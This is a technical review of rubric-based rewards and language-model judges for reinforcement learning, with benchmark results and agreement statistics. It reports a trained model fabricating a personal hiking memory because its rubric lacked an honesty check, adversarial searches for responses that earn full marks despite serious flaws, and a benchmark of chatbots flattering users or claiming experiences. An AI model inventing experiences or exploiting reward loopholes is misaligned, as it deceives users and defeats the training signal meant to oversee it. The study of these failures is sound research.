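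Some examples from Viswanathan and colleagues suggest why. When asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", the policy wrote two good ones. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Training used only the pairs with the widest gaps, so a reward model that gives equally good sentences very different scores fills the training set with pairs that teach the policy about wording. The judge without a checklist made the opposite mistake and gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and one full of garbled text in several languages. RewardBench counts only which response scored higher, not how large the gap was, so a developer choosing a judge by its RewardBench score could easily choose the wrong one.

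### Tests that a program can mark

IFEval is useful here because several teams ran it. It has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a harder test of instruction following in *AdvancedIF*. Experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics, which cover long lists of instructions, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and standing instructions from the developer. To train Llama 4 Maverick, the researchers used other prompts, with rubrics written by a model. A separate copy of Maverick, already fine-tuned on human verdicts, was the judge during training, and o3-mini graded the test.

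Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe work at the Chinese company Ant Group on language models' writing and emotional intelligence. They built more than 10,000 rubrics, some by hand and some with language models, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples. Its average score on seven tests rose from 65.29 to 70.50. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, averaged 68.08. Over a third of the gain came from one test, Judgemark, which measures how well a model grades creative writing. The average gain on the other six was 3.9 points.

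The smallest experiment is by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 of the AdvancedIF prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash judging each criterion separately, and spent about $12 on judging.

| Policy | Test graded by a language model | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | InFoBench: 78.1 → 84.1 | 77.3 → 78.6 |
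| Llama 4 Maverick | AdvancedIF: 51.4 → 58.1 | 89.9 → 90.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Creative Writing: 77.82 → 81.89 | 83.55 → 81.70 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AdvancedIF, 81 prompts: 75.6 → 79.5 | no significant change |

Every policy gained about four to seven points when a language model did the grading, but scores barely changed when a program did. Even the 1.3-point gain from checklists may be noise, since Viswanathan and colleagues found that IFEval scores varied moderately among their trained models.

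The judged gains may still be real. Llama 4 Maverick had little room to improve on IFEval, and training a model to follow instructions such as avoiding commas doesn't require a rubric, because a program can supply the reward. But if rubric training made models generally better at following instructions, their IFEval scores should have risen at least a little.

The Autorubric result is weak. Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten saved versions of the policy on the same 81 prompts and reported the best one, which they acknowledge tends to overstate the gain. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank from 3.9 points to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant. But responses also became a third shorter during training, so the higher scores didn't come from longer responses.

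Ant Group's model had mixed results on other tests with checkable answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose by 4.2 points, a little over one problem out of 30, but its scores fell by 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond. Huang and colleagues describe the model's general abilities as preserved, which is fair for the average of its five reasoning tests (73.80 before, 73.37 after) but understates the drop in programming. Its scores on two other tests of instruction following, Collie and IFScale, rose by 4.5 and 6.1 points. However, the first phase of training included rewards from programs, so the gains can't be attributed to rubrics alone.

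Scores on GPQA-Diamond rose when Gunjal and colleagues trained on science prompts that matched its subjects, and fell when Ant Group trained on writing and empathy. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on different types of rubrics separately. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on IFEval by 5.9 points and Collie by 6.0, while training only on instruction following lowered the score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2. They call this a seesaw effect, and because of it they trained in two phases, starting with instruction following.

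The preprint *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also addresses uneven progress. Its method groups criteria by the capability they test and gives extra help to weak capabilities. The reported gains on scientific questions reach 7.43 over the starting model and 7.60 over reinforcement learning that ignores these groups. If both maximums come from the same set of tests, at least one of the rival methods left its model slightly worse than before training.

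### What the judged gains reward

One of Ant Group's own examples shows what a rubric can miss. The researchers wanted replies that sounded less like a machine, and their style rubric asked for short, plain sentences and quiet emotion. Someone then asked the model when in its life it had felt most alive. The original Qwen model explained that it has no personal experiences and invited the user to share a story. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps that never happened, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache". The rubric had no criterion for honesty. (The reply isn't plain either, so the training seems to have missed part of its stated target as well.)

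Results from He and colleagues give another reason to check what a test counts. They compared three rewards on AdvancedIF. One gave credit only if a response satisfied every criterion, another gave credit for the fraction satisfied, and the third averaged the two. The all-or-nothing reward reached 58.1, against 53.6 for the fractional reward. But AdvancedIF also counts a response only if it satisfies every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trained the policy on the same quantity that the test measured. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, the fractional reward did better, by 64.4 to 56.4.

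The mixed reward's published average of 55.7 is between the other two, but its three category scores average 52.8. At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong, and the mixed reward may have come last. The strict reward suits this task better than it would medical advice. A user who gives six formatting instructions wants all six followed, but a reply that sends an injured man to hospital is still valuable if it doesn't ask which blood thinner he takes.

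### Research plans and human experts

The best human evidence comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). Working mainly at Meta, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to write research plans. Running every proposed experiment would be too expensive, so they took their criteria from published papers. A language model extracted the research goal from each paper, along with ten features that a good plan for that goal should have, and the model being trained received only the goal.

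A frozen copy of the starting model judged the plans. Its judgments were useful because it had the rubric, and checking a plan for a known feature is easier than thinking of the feature. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, where a frozen judge reads supporting material that the policy never sees. In the research-plan experiment, a criterion counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and justifying its choices. The policy lost reward if its plan exceeded 750 words, because plans had kept getting longer in early runs.

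The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per assessment. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. The trained model's average grade was modestly higher, at 7.89 out of 10 compared with 7.31 for the original.

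| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more complete, but also more complicated and somewhat harder to follow. Goel and colleagues think this happened because the judge was poor at assessing cost and effort. Its scores for efficiency kept rising during training, while a stronger judge found that efficiency was getting worse. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which would lead to better research. Because the study compares the trained model with the same model before training, it shows that people value the result of rubric training, but not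 that training with a direct grade or a reward model would have done worse.

For medical papers and recent preprints in other sciences, only a jury of three language models graded the plans. The relative gains were 12–22% according to the abstract and 10–15% according to the results section. On the machine-learning plans, the jury's majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A jury that noisy can still detect an average improvement over hundreds of plans, but it could also favor detail, as the training judge did, and the experts had reservations about that detail.

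The same team also tested which parts of the reward mattered, using a smaller policy and Claude 4 Sonnet as the grader. The full method raised the share of satisfied criteria from 12.0% to 29.7%. Training with only the general guidelines reached 20.9%, and training with only the criteria for each goal reached 19.8%. This partly supports the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that generic rubrics are not enough, although here the specific criteria alone did no better. The grader applied both the guidelines and the criteria, so leaving either out of training removed something the test measured. Fine-tuning the model to imitate reference plans cut its score to 3.4%. Imitation also did worse than any reward in the HealthBench comparison.

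### Use by developers

Some developers have taken the method beyond small experiments. Ant Group released its trained model, Rubicon-preview, for anyone to download. According to Goel and colleagues, the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI used prompt-specific rubrics to improve writing. Meta's AdvancedIF experiment used a large model the company had already released, but He and colleagues present the experiment as research, not as an account of how Meta trains its products.

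A developer's decision to use rubrics suggests that the results seemed worthwhile, but outsiders usually can't see the evidence behind it. Huang and colleagues say they had people score responses on a large scale and that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect those scores, but the results they report for Rubicon-preview are the benchmark scores.

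## Who writes the rubrics, and what makes one useful?

In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained with physicians' rubrics did no better than one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. Both sets of rubrics were reasonably good, so the result doesn't show that the author is unimportant. A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate, and in some tests a judge picked the better of two responses less often with a rubric than without one.

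Most comparisons of rubrics use pairs of responses in which the better one is already known, as RewardBench does. This takes little compute because it needs no training run, but it tests only whether scoring with a rubric favors the better of two existing responses, not what a policy would learn from that rubric.

### Four kinds of author

Rubrics written by experts take the most work. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) describes writing them as tedious even for a specialist, who must decide for each query which aspects matter, how finely to divide them, and how to weigh accuracy against safety. Experts know which omissions are dangerous, but their rubrics still have gaps because nobody thinks of everything a response might get wrong.

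Having a language model write the rubric from a reference answer is much cheaper, but someone has to supply a good answer for every prompt. The rubric can also end up describing that answer, so a reply that takes a different but sound approach loses points. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to this especially for open-ended tasks, where the right trade-offs depend on context.

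Without a reference answer, the cost falls to a single call to a model. The *RubricHub* team warns of "rubric drift", in which the criteria become generic, invented or unrelated to what responses actually contain. Dhole compared rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote from the query alone with those of HealthBench's physicians, matching each criterion to its closest counterpart on the other side. The overlap in wording was low and the overlap in meaning only moderate. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations brought it closer. (This measures imitation, so a useful criterion that no physician wrote counts as a mistake.)

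The last option is to train a model to write rubrics. This takes a large set of labelled preferences, but afterwards a small model can write rubrics with little compute. It will also learn whatever tastes the labels reflect, good or bad.

### What the criteria need

Developers commonly require a rubric to rest on expert knowledge, cover everything that matters, weight criteria by importance, and consist of criteria that a judge can assess one at a time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spell out the last requirement in *Rubric Armor*. Each criterion should be atomic (it checks a single requirement), self-contained (it states the facts needed to check it), and non-overlapping (it doesn't reward a feature that another criterion already rewards).

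The question about the father who hit his head shows what goes wrong otherwise:

| Fault | Original criterion | Repaired criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Gives safe advice about the fall | Tells her to take him for emergency assessment now, even without symptoms |
| | | Avoids suggesting ibuprofen or aspirin |
| Compound | Explains the danger and the warning signs | Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull |
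| | | Lists at least two warning signs, such as confusion or vomiting |

The vague criterion leaves the judge to decide what safe advice would be. Under the compound one, a reply that explains the bleeding but lists no warning signs must get either full credit or none. Splitting a criterion also means dividing its points. If the compound criterion was worth 5 points and each half is also worth 5, the topic counts double.

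Revising a criterion can also make it too narrow. "Mentions subdural haematoma" covers a single point and is easy to check, but a reply that explained the same danger in plain English would fail it.

Generated rubrics don't always meet the standards set for them. In one example from *RubricHub*, its method turns the generic check "Is the code correct?" into "Does the code handle edge case with O(n) complexity?" The new version is stricter, but it combines two requirements and doesn't name the edge case. The same paper recommends 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, yet its medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

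### How much detail helps

Dhole used HealthBench, which has criteria at several levels of detail, to test which level works best for a judge. The judges, Qwen models of various sizes, had to score a physician's reply above a poor one. They did this with no rubric, with five broad headings such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria shared across many conversations, or with the rubric specific to the conversation being judged.

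The conversation-specific rubrics gave the highest accuracy, but the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. Coarser criteria often produced ties because both replies satisfied them.

The test favoured specific rubrics, though. To produce the poor replies, Dhole gave a model the right question and rubrics from unrelated conversations, and told it to follow them. A reply about a head injury written to satisfy criteria about a child's rash will miss most of the criteria about bleeding. During training, all the rollouts respond to the same prompt and most are on topic, so the judge has to detect much smaller differences.

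### Using sample answers to sharpen a rubric

One way to find criteria that separate similar answers is to write them with sample answers as a reference. *RubricHub* does this in three stages. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each write candidate criteria, given a sample response and a list of principles to follow. Another model call then merges their lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model examines two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for what distinguishes an excellent response from a good one. This coarse-to-fine approach is meant to keep strong policies from satisfying the whole rubric early.

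The team trained Qwen3-14B on rubrics from successive versions of the method. With rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one step, the trained model scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the sample responses and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging several models' lists raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2.

A separate experiment kept the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only the rubrics, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The three-stage procedure probably explains only part of the gain, and a stronger model writing the rubrics may have contributed more. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the original rubrics, and rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one step had already reached 60.9, though on different questions.

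Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use sample answers to find criteria that are too broad. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
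3. One filter removes criteria that favour a response from the weak model Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On average this turned 7.4 criteria into about 20. Shen and colleagues justify the second filter with a formula for how often a rubric picks the wrong response. In the simplest case, with m equally good and equally weighted criteria,

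probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mμ² / 2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])

Here μ is how strongly each criterion points toward the better response, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. If the errors were independent, every added criterion would help. With a correlation of 0.3, however, 7 criteria are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to 3.0, so adding criteria that check nearly the same thing hardly improves a rubric.

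The method therefore also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together. Two criteria with a correlation of 0.8 would each get about three quarters of the weight of an unrelated one. These weights ignore how important each criterion is, so Shen and colleagues recommend them only when no single criterion dominates. In a response about a head injury, for example, the criterion that it advises going to hospital would clearly dominate.

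The researchers tested the rubrics on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on about 10,000 human preferences from the PPE collection. The model that judged each pair also wrote the rubrics. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| What the judge used | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
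|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined rubric, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Naive rubrics, written from the prompt alone, lowered GPT-4o's JudgeBench score by almost 13 points, to below chance. That seems odd for criteria that are merely generic, but ties may be part of the reason. A response wins only if its total is strictly higher, so a rubric that both responses satisfy equally would produce no winner and could count as an error.

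Yang and colleagues, who gave half credit for ties, got less drastic results. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote rubrics from the prompt and GPT-4.1 mini judged, accuracy ranged from 54% to 71% across the four parts of JudgeBench. The 13-point drop, which came from one setup, therefore won't necessarily occur with every rubric written from the prompt.

The source of the sample responses also matters at least as much as the splitting. When Shen and colleagues took all their sample responses from GPT-4o, the refined rubrics reached 62.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 66.8% for unrefined rubrics that drew on Gemini's responses as well. A developer without a second strong model to sample from would probably benefit much less.

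Training on refined rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a separate test of general abilities, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Training on the unrefined rubrics with sample responses raised it to 79.2%. These gains are more modest than the gains reported in the abstract, where the method raised the reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. Each policy apparently earned that reward from its own rubric, and a policy that starts with a low score on a strict rubric has more room to improve.

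Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter favoring GPT-4o over Llama 3 8B can be wrong. People sometimes prefer a short, cautious reply or a refusal, which may come from the weaker model. They suggest turning the filter off for such topics. When Yang and colleagues ran the method with equal weights, it scored 80.9% on safety pairs, compared with 89.9% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. It is unclear whether the filter caused the gap.

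### Learning from preferences

Recorded preferences contain information that sample answers lack, namely which answer was better. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use them to train a rubric writer and a judge together. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B, and both first imitate examples of rubrics and judgements. After that, training alternates between them:

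- The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per prompt. The judge reads the rubric and two responses and earns a reward for choosing the preferred response, with a further reward for addressing every criterion.
- The judge stays fixed. The writer earns a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response, and 0 otherwise.

The rubric writer receives only the prompt, so it can't just describe the winning response. But its reward doesn't require the criteria to be good, so it can learn a bias toward length from the labels, as a reward model can.

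The resulting pair of models, Rubric-ARM, chose correctly in 74.8% of cases on average over ten tests. The same models scored 58.9% without any training, and an earlier version trained only to imitate examples scored 70.1%, so most of the gain came from imitation. Xu and colleagues argue for training the judge before the writer, because an unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy reward. Reversing the order lowered the average to 72.4%, although nearly three quarters of that drop came from one test of precise instruction following.

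Rubric-ARM raised the average IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 77.3 to about 81 when used as a reward in GRPO. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one shows a clear gain on a test scored by a program.

A trained rubric writer may depend on the judge it was trained with, however. Yang and colleagues took only the rubric writer from Rubric-ARM and gave its rubrics to GPT-4.1 mini, which scored each response separately. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 68.5%, slightly below the 70.1% for rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote without special training. Gemini is probably the stronger rubric writer to begin with, so the change of judge may not explain the gap. Still, the result gives developers reason to retest a trained writer before pairing it with a new judge.

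Jia and colleagues at Alibaba go further and have the judge write a new rubric for every pair of responses. The judge starts from a meta-rubric, a fixed set of general principles for choosing and weighting criteria. It lists the differences in meaning between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria relevant to those differences. It scores each criterion from −2, if the first response is clearly worse, to +2, if it is clearly better. The overall preference is the weighted average of these scores, as in explicit aggregation.

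When a program can check a requirement, such as a word limit, the method adds the result to this score or subtracts it. Comparing every pair of 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons, so the method picks one rollout at random and compares the other 15 with it.

A model proposes edits to the general principles, and a search keeps the versions that make the judge's verdicts agree best with human labels. For specialised areas such as creative writing, people examine the judge's mistakes and approve each change. They can correct the grading standard without retraining any model.

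With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the system averaged 89.4% on four sets of preference pairs. Leaving out the list of differences lowered this to 87.5%, and scoring each response separately lowered it to 86.1%. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison reached 84.3%, but it had only 8 billion parameters, so much of the gap may come from the difference in size.

In training, the system beat an ordinary reward model by an average of 2.9 points over five tests. About 2.1 of those points came from Judgemark, which also supplied much of Ant Group's gain. The extra precision also makes grading less transparent. Nobody can review the criteria in advance because they don't exist until the judge has seen both responses, and the judge could choose criteria that suit whichever response it already favours.

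### Attacking the rubric before training

A rubric can separate every sample answer correctly and still miss a fault that none of the samples contained. Yang and colleagues look for such faults with a method called RubricArmor. One model writes a response that should earn full marks despite a serious defect. A judge confirms that it earns full marks, and a separate check confirms that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

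In one of their examples, about the capital of France, the original rubric checked only that the answer was Paris, so a response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric adds a criterion that catches this error. In another example, the rubric required a definition of convergence without stating what the definition should contain, and a wrong definition passed. The repair puts the required content in the criterion itself.

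Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Rubrics improved using responses that were not designed as attacks reached 72.8%, so the deliberate search for loopholes accounted for much of the gain. Yang and colleagues also report that their method gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning.

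The method can repair only the faults its attacker finds. The same language model attacks the rubric, checks quality and makes the repairs, so a medical error it doesn't recognise will probably go undetected at every step. A response could also make any number of false statements about Paris. Writing a criterion for each would be useless, and a general ban on factual errors would again leave the judge to identify them.

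### When a rubric helps a judge

Xu and colleagues compared a commercial judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with and without a rubric from GPT-4.1 mini. Neither model had any special training for the task. The rubric raised average accuracy over ten tests from 64.9% to 71.3%, but the effect varied greatly:

| Test | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2 | 42.5 |
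| RewardBench 2, staying on the question | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| InfoBench, detailed instructions | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer3, general preferences | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 89.6 | 79.6 |

The largest gains came where a prompt contained requirements that a judge could overlook. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a user wrote a sentence about the horrors of war and then asked whether a thumb war is violent. A judge without a rubric preferred a response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM generated a rubric with a strict rule that the response address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

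In ordinary chat, the judge was already right nine times out of ten without a rubric, and adding one made it less accurate. A short rubric can lead the judge to give too little weight to the difference that decides which response is better, and adding up separate verdicts on each item leaves out anything the rubric doesn't list.

The training results from Shen and colleagues suggest how much harm this can do. With rubrics written with sample responses, Llama 3.1 8B's overall BiGGen score barely changed, but its safety score fell from 70.1% to 61.0%. With the refined rubrics, the safety score was 70.9%. Before using a rubric as a reward, a developer should therefore check that the judge does better with it than without it on the kind of prompt the policy will see. The developer should also check safety separately, since an average can hide a drop.

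## How closely do language model judges agree with human raters?

A judge can misread responses even with a good rubric. To measure how often this happens, researchers have people grade the same responses against the same criteria and compare the verdicts. The best judges nearly match people on specific criteria, such as whether a response states a particular fact. They do worse on tone and taste, where several judges may agree on a verdict that people reject. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary responses, but a judge used in training grades responses from a policy that is being trained to get high scores from that judge.

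### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the judge can't tell whether a response meets a criterion. For example, if responses satisfy nearly every criterion, a judge that passes everything will agree with people nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes into account how often two raters would agree by chance, given how often each of them marks a criterion as satisfied:

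kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a physician each grade 100 criteria and agree on 88. If each marks 50 as satisfied, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If each marks 90 as satisfied, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa is 0.33.

| | Both mark 50 satisfied | Both mark 90 satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Both say satisfied | 44 | 84 |
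| Both say not satisfied | 44 | 4 |
| Only the judge says satisfied | 6 | 6 |
| Only the physician says satisfied | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88% | 67% |

In the second case, the physician found ten failures and the judge caught four of them. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy also reveal this, while percent agreement hides it. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is twice the number of times both raters gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each rater gave it. Here it is 0.93 for "satisfied" and 0.40 for "not satisfied". Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, which some papers multiply by 100. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on the criteria the physician passed and on those the physician failed.

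The difference between percent agreement and kappa matters during training because an improving policy satisfies more of the criteria. Percent agreement can then stay at 88% while the judge misses most of the remaining faults. Kappa also depends on the pass rate, so kappas from datasets with very different pass rates are hard to compare.

Pairwise preference accuracy, which RewardBench uses, measures only how often the judge picks the preferred response. A judge can score well on it even if many of its verdicts on individual responses are wrong, as long as it makes similar mistakes on both responses in a pair.

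### How well people agree with each other

A judge's agreement with human raters should be compared with the raters' agreement with each other. Two physicians might disagree about whether "keep an eye on him" counts as explaining a danger, and no judge can match both of them. A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and an expert is excellent if two experts also reach 0.6, but poor if they reach 0.9.

Language model judges can appear to agree with people more closely than people agree with each other if the judges are compared with an average of several people's scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) shows this using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people graded each answer. On whether an answer did what the task required, the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.474, and the correlation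 between a judge's scores and one person's averaged 0.418. When the judges were compared with the average of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.519. An average is easier to match because it smooths out each person's quirks. A fair test sets one person aside and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining people.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies a test of this kind to 50 HealthBench cases that at least three physicians had graded. A Gemini model scored 86.5%, which was 0.8 points below the physicians' own level. A DeepSeek model was 5.6 points below the physicians, and a third model, Luna, scored 62.7%, or 24.6 points below them. The uncertainty is large because there were so few cases. Luna's true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 46 points, and the results for the other two judges are compatible with no gap.

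### Verdicts on specific criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues report the largest of these comparisons with experts in an appendix. It covers responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to 100 medical and 100 science prompts, and uses about 3,200 expert verdicts on individual criteria in each field. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored between 79.4 and 81.3 in macro-F1. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

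Mahmoud and colleagues say the frontier judges' scores fall within the range of human agreement reported for HealthBench and PRBench, another rubric-based benchmark. This is indirect evidence of parity, because the human figures come from different responses and criteria. The four judges are quite different, yet all scored about 80. Some criteria may be too ambiguous for anyone to do better, or the models may share a way of interpreting them that differs from the experts'. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

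In the same appendix, grading each criterion separately instead of the whole rubric in one call changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points on the medical responses. This makes grading a whole rubric in one call less of a concern than it seemed earlier.

Xie and colleagues tested their actual training judge on rollouts from training, which is a less common kind of test. They sampled 100 mathematics solutions evenly from training steps 20 to 200, and two of them graded all 664 rubric items. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with the human grades on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When both the judge and the humans linked an item to a specific step of the solution, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time, which is less reassuring for a method that gives each step its own reward.

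These two raters knew the method and had an interest in its success, and the paper doesn't report how well they agreed with each other. Mathematics is also easier to grade than most open-ended work. In a separate check, the researchers had the judge grade ten of the solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on whether a criterion was satisfied matched 98.3% of the time. Most of its disagreement with people is therefore probably not random, so averaging several of its grades would do little to remove it.

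*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with pairs of people on a benchmark that tests whether chatbots behave in ways that could make users too attached to them, such as flattering them or claiming human experiences. Six recruited annotators worked in pairs on 90 responses, checking each response against one requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators in a pair agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

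A second study, with 180 new responses, found a wider gap. The annotators agreed with each other on 86.7%, while Claude agreed with them on 82.2%. The other two judges did worse:

| Requirement: the chatbot should not … | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent personal experiences | 95.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Express emotions of its own | 85.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
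| Defer to users who are wrong | 80.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Flatter the user | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Try to prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| All nine requirements | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

Each requirement had only 20 responses, so small differences between rows mean little. Claude also had an advantage because the researchers had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each requirement. They gave GPT-5.4 the same rubric without revising it to suit that model. A published rubric's reported agreement with human raters may not hold when a different judge uses it.

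Agreement can also vary between measures within a single benchmark. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) tests whether a model asks the right questions before it starts a scientific computing task. On 80 cases with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached kappas of 0.64 and 0.70 on one of the two main measures, but only 0.47 each on the other.

### Learning the graders' conventions

Some disagreement may come from grading conventions that a criterion's text doesn't state. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on RiceChem, a set of college chemistry answers that people had graded on yes-or-no criteria. The judge agreed with the graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions. Agreement rose to 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples, which resolved 54 disagreements but created 32 new ones.

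In an earlier study, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned for the task, had reached 86.8%. RoBERTa is unlikely to contain more chemistry knowledge than Gemini, but training on the graders' decisions could have taught it how much detail they expected and which loose wordings they accepted. Training a small judge may therefore be worth trying for a developer who has a few thousand human verdicts in a narrow field.

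### Choosing the better of two responses

Gunjal and colleagues used pairs of responses to test how a judge's size affects its agreement with human preferences. Giving the judge a rubric helped smaller models agree more with the preferred choices and made performance more even across sizes. This is encouraging for training, where small judges are much cheaper to run. But the rejected responses were created by editing, so each pair contained a deliberate difference. In training, two rollouts from the same policy may differ only in emphasis or in a detail that neither handles well.

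The research plans described earlier were closer to that situation because they came from a policy before and after training. The jury of language models agreed only weakly with the experts on those plans. Judging which of two plans is better overall is also harder than finding a particular fact in a response.

### Disputed criteria

A judge can do well on average but poorly on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, so the weakest judge did only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50%.

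That description fits *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, and its labels do not come directly from people. Four language models first grade every criterion, and the benchmark drops those on which they all agree. The models then reconsider the disputed criteria one at a time. If the dispute continues, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments and decide. (Another benchmark that tests 18 judges, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), does have human labels throughout, but it covers the work of agents.)

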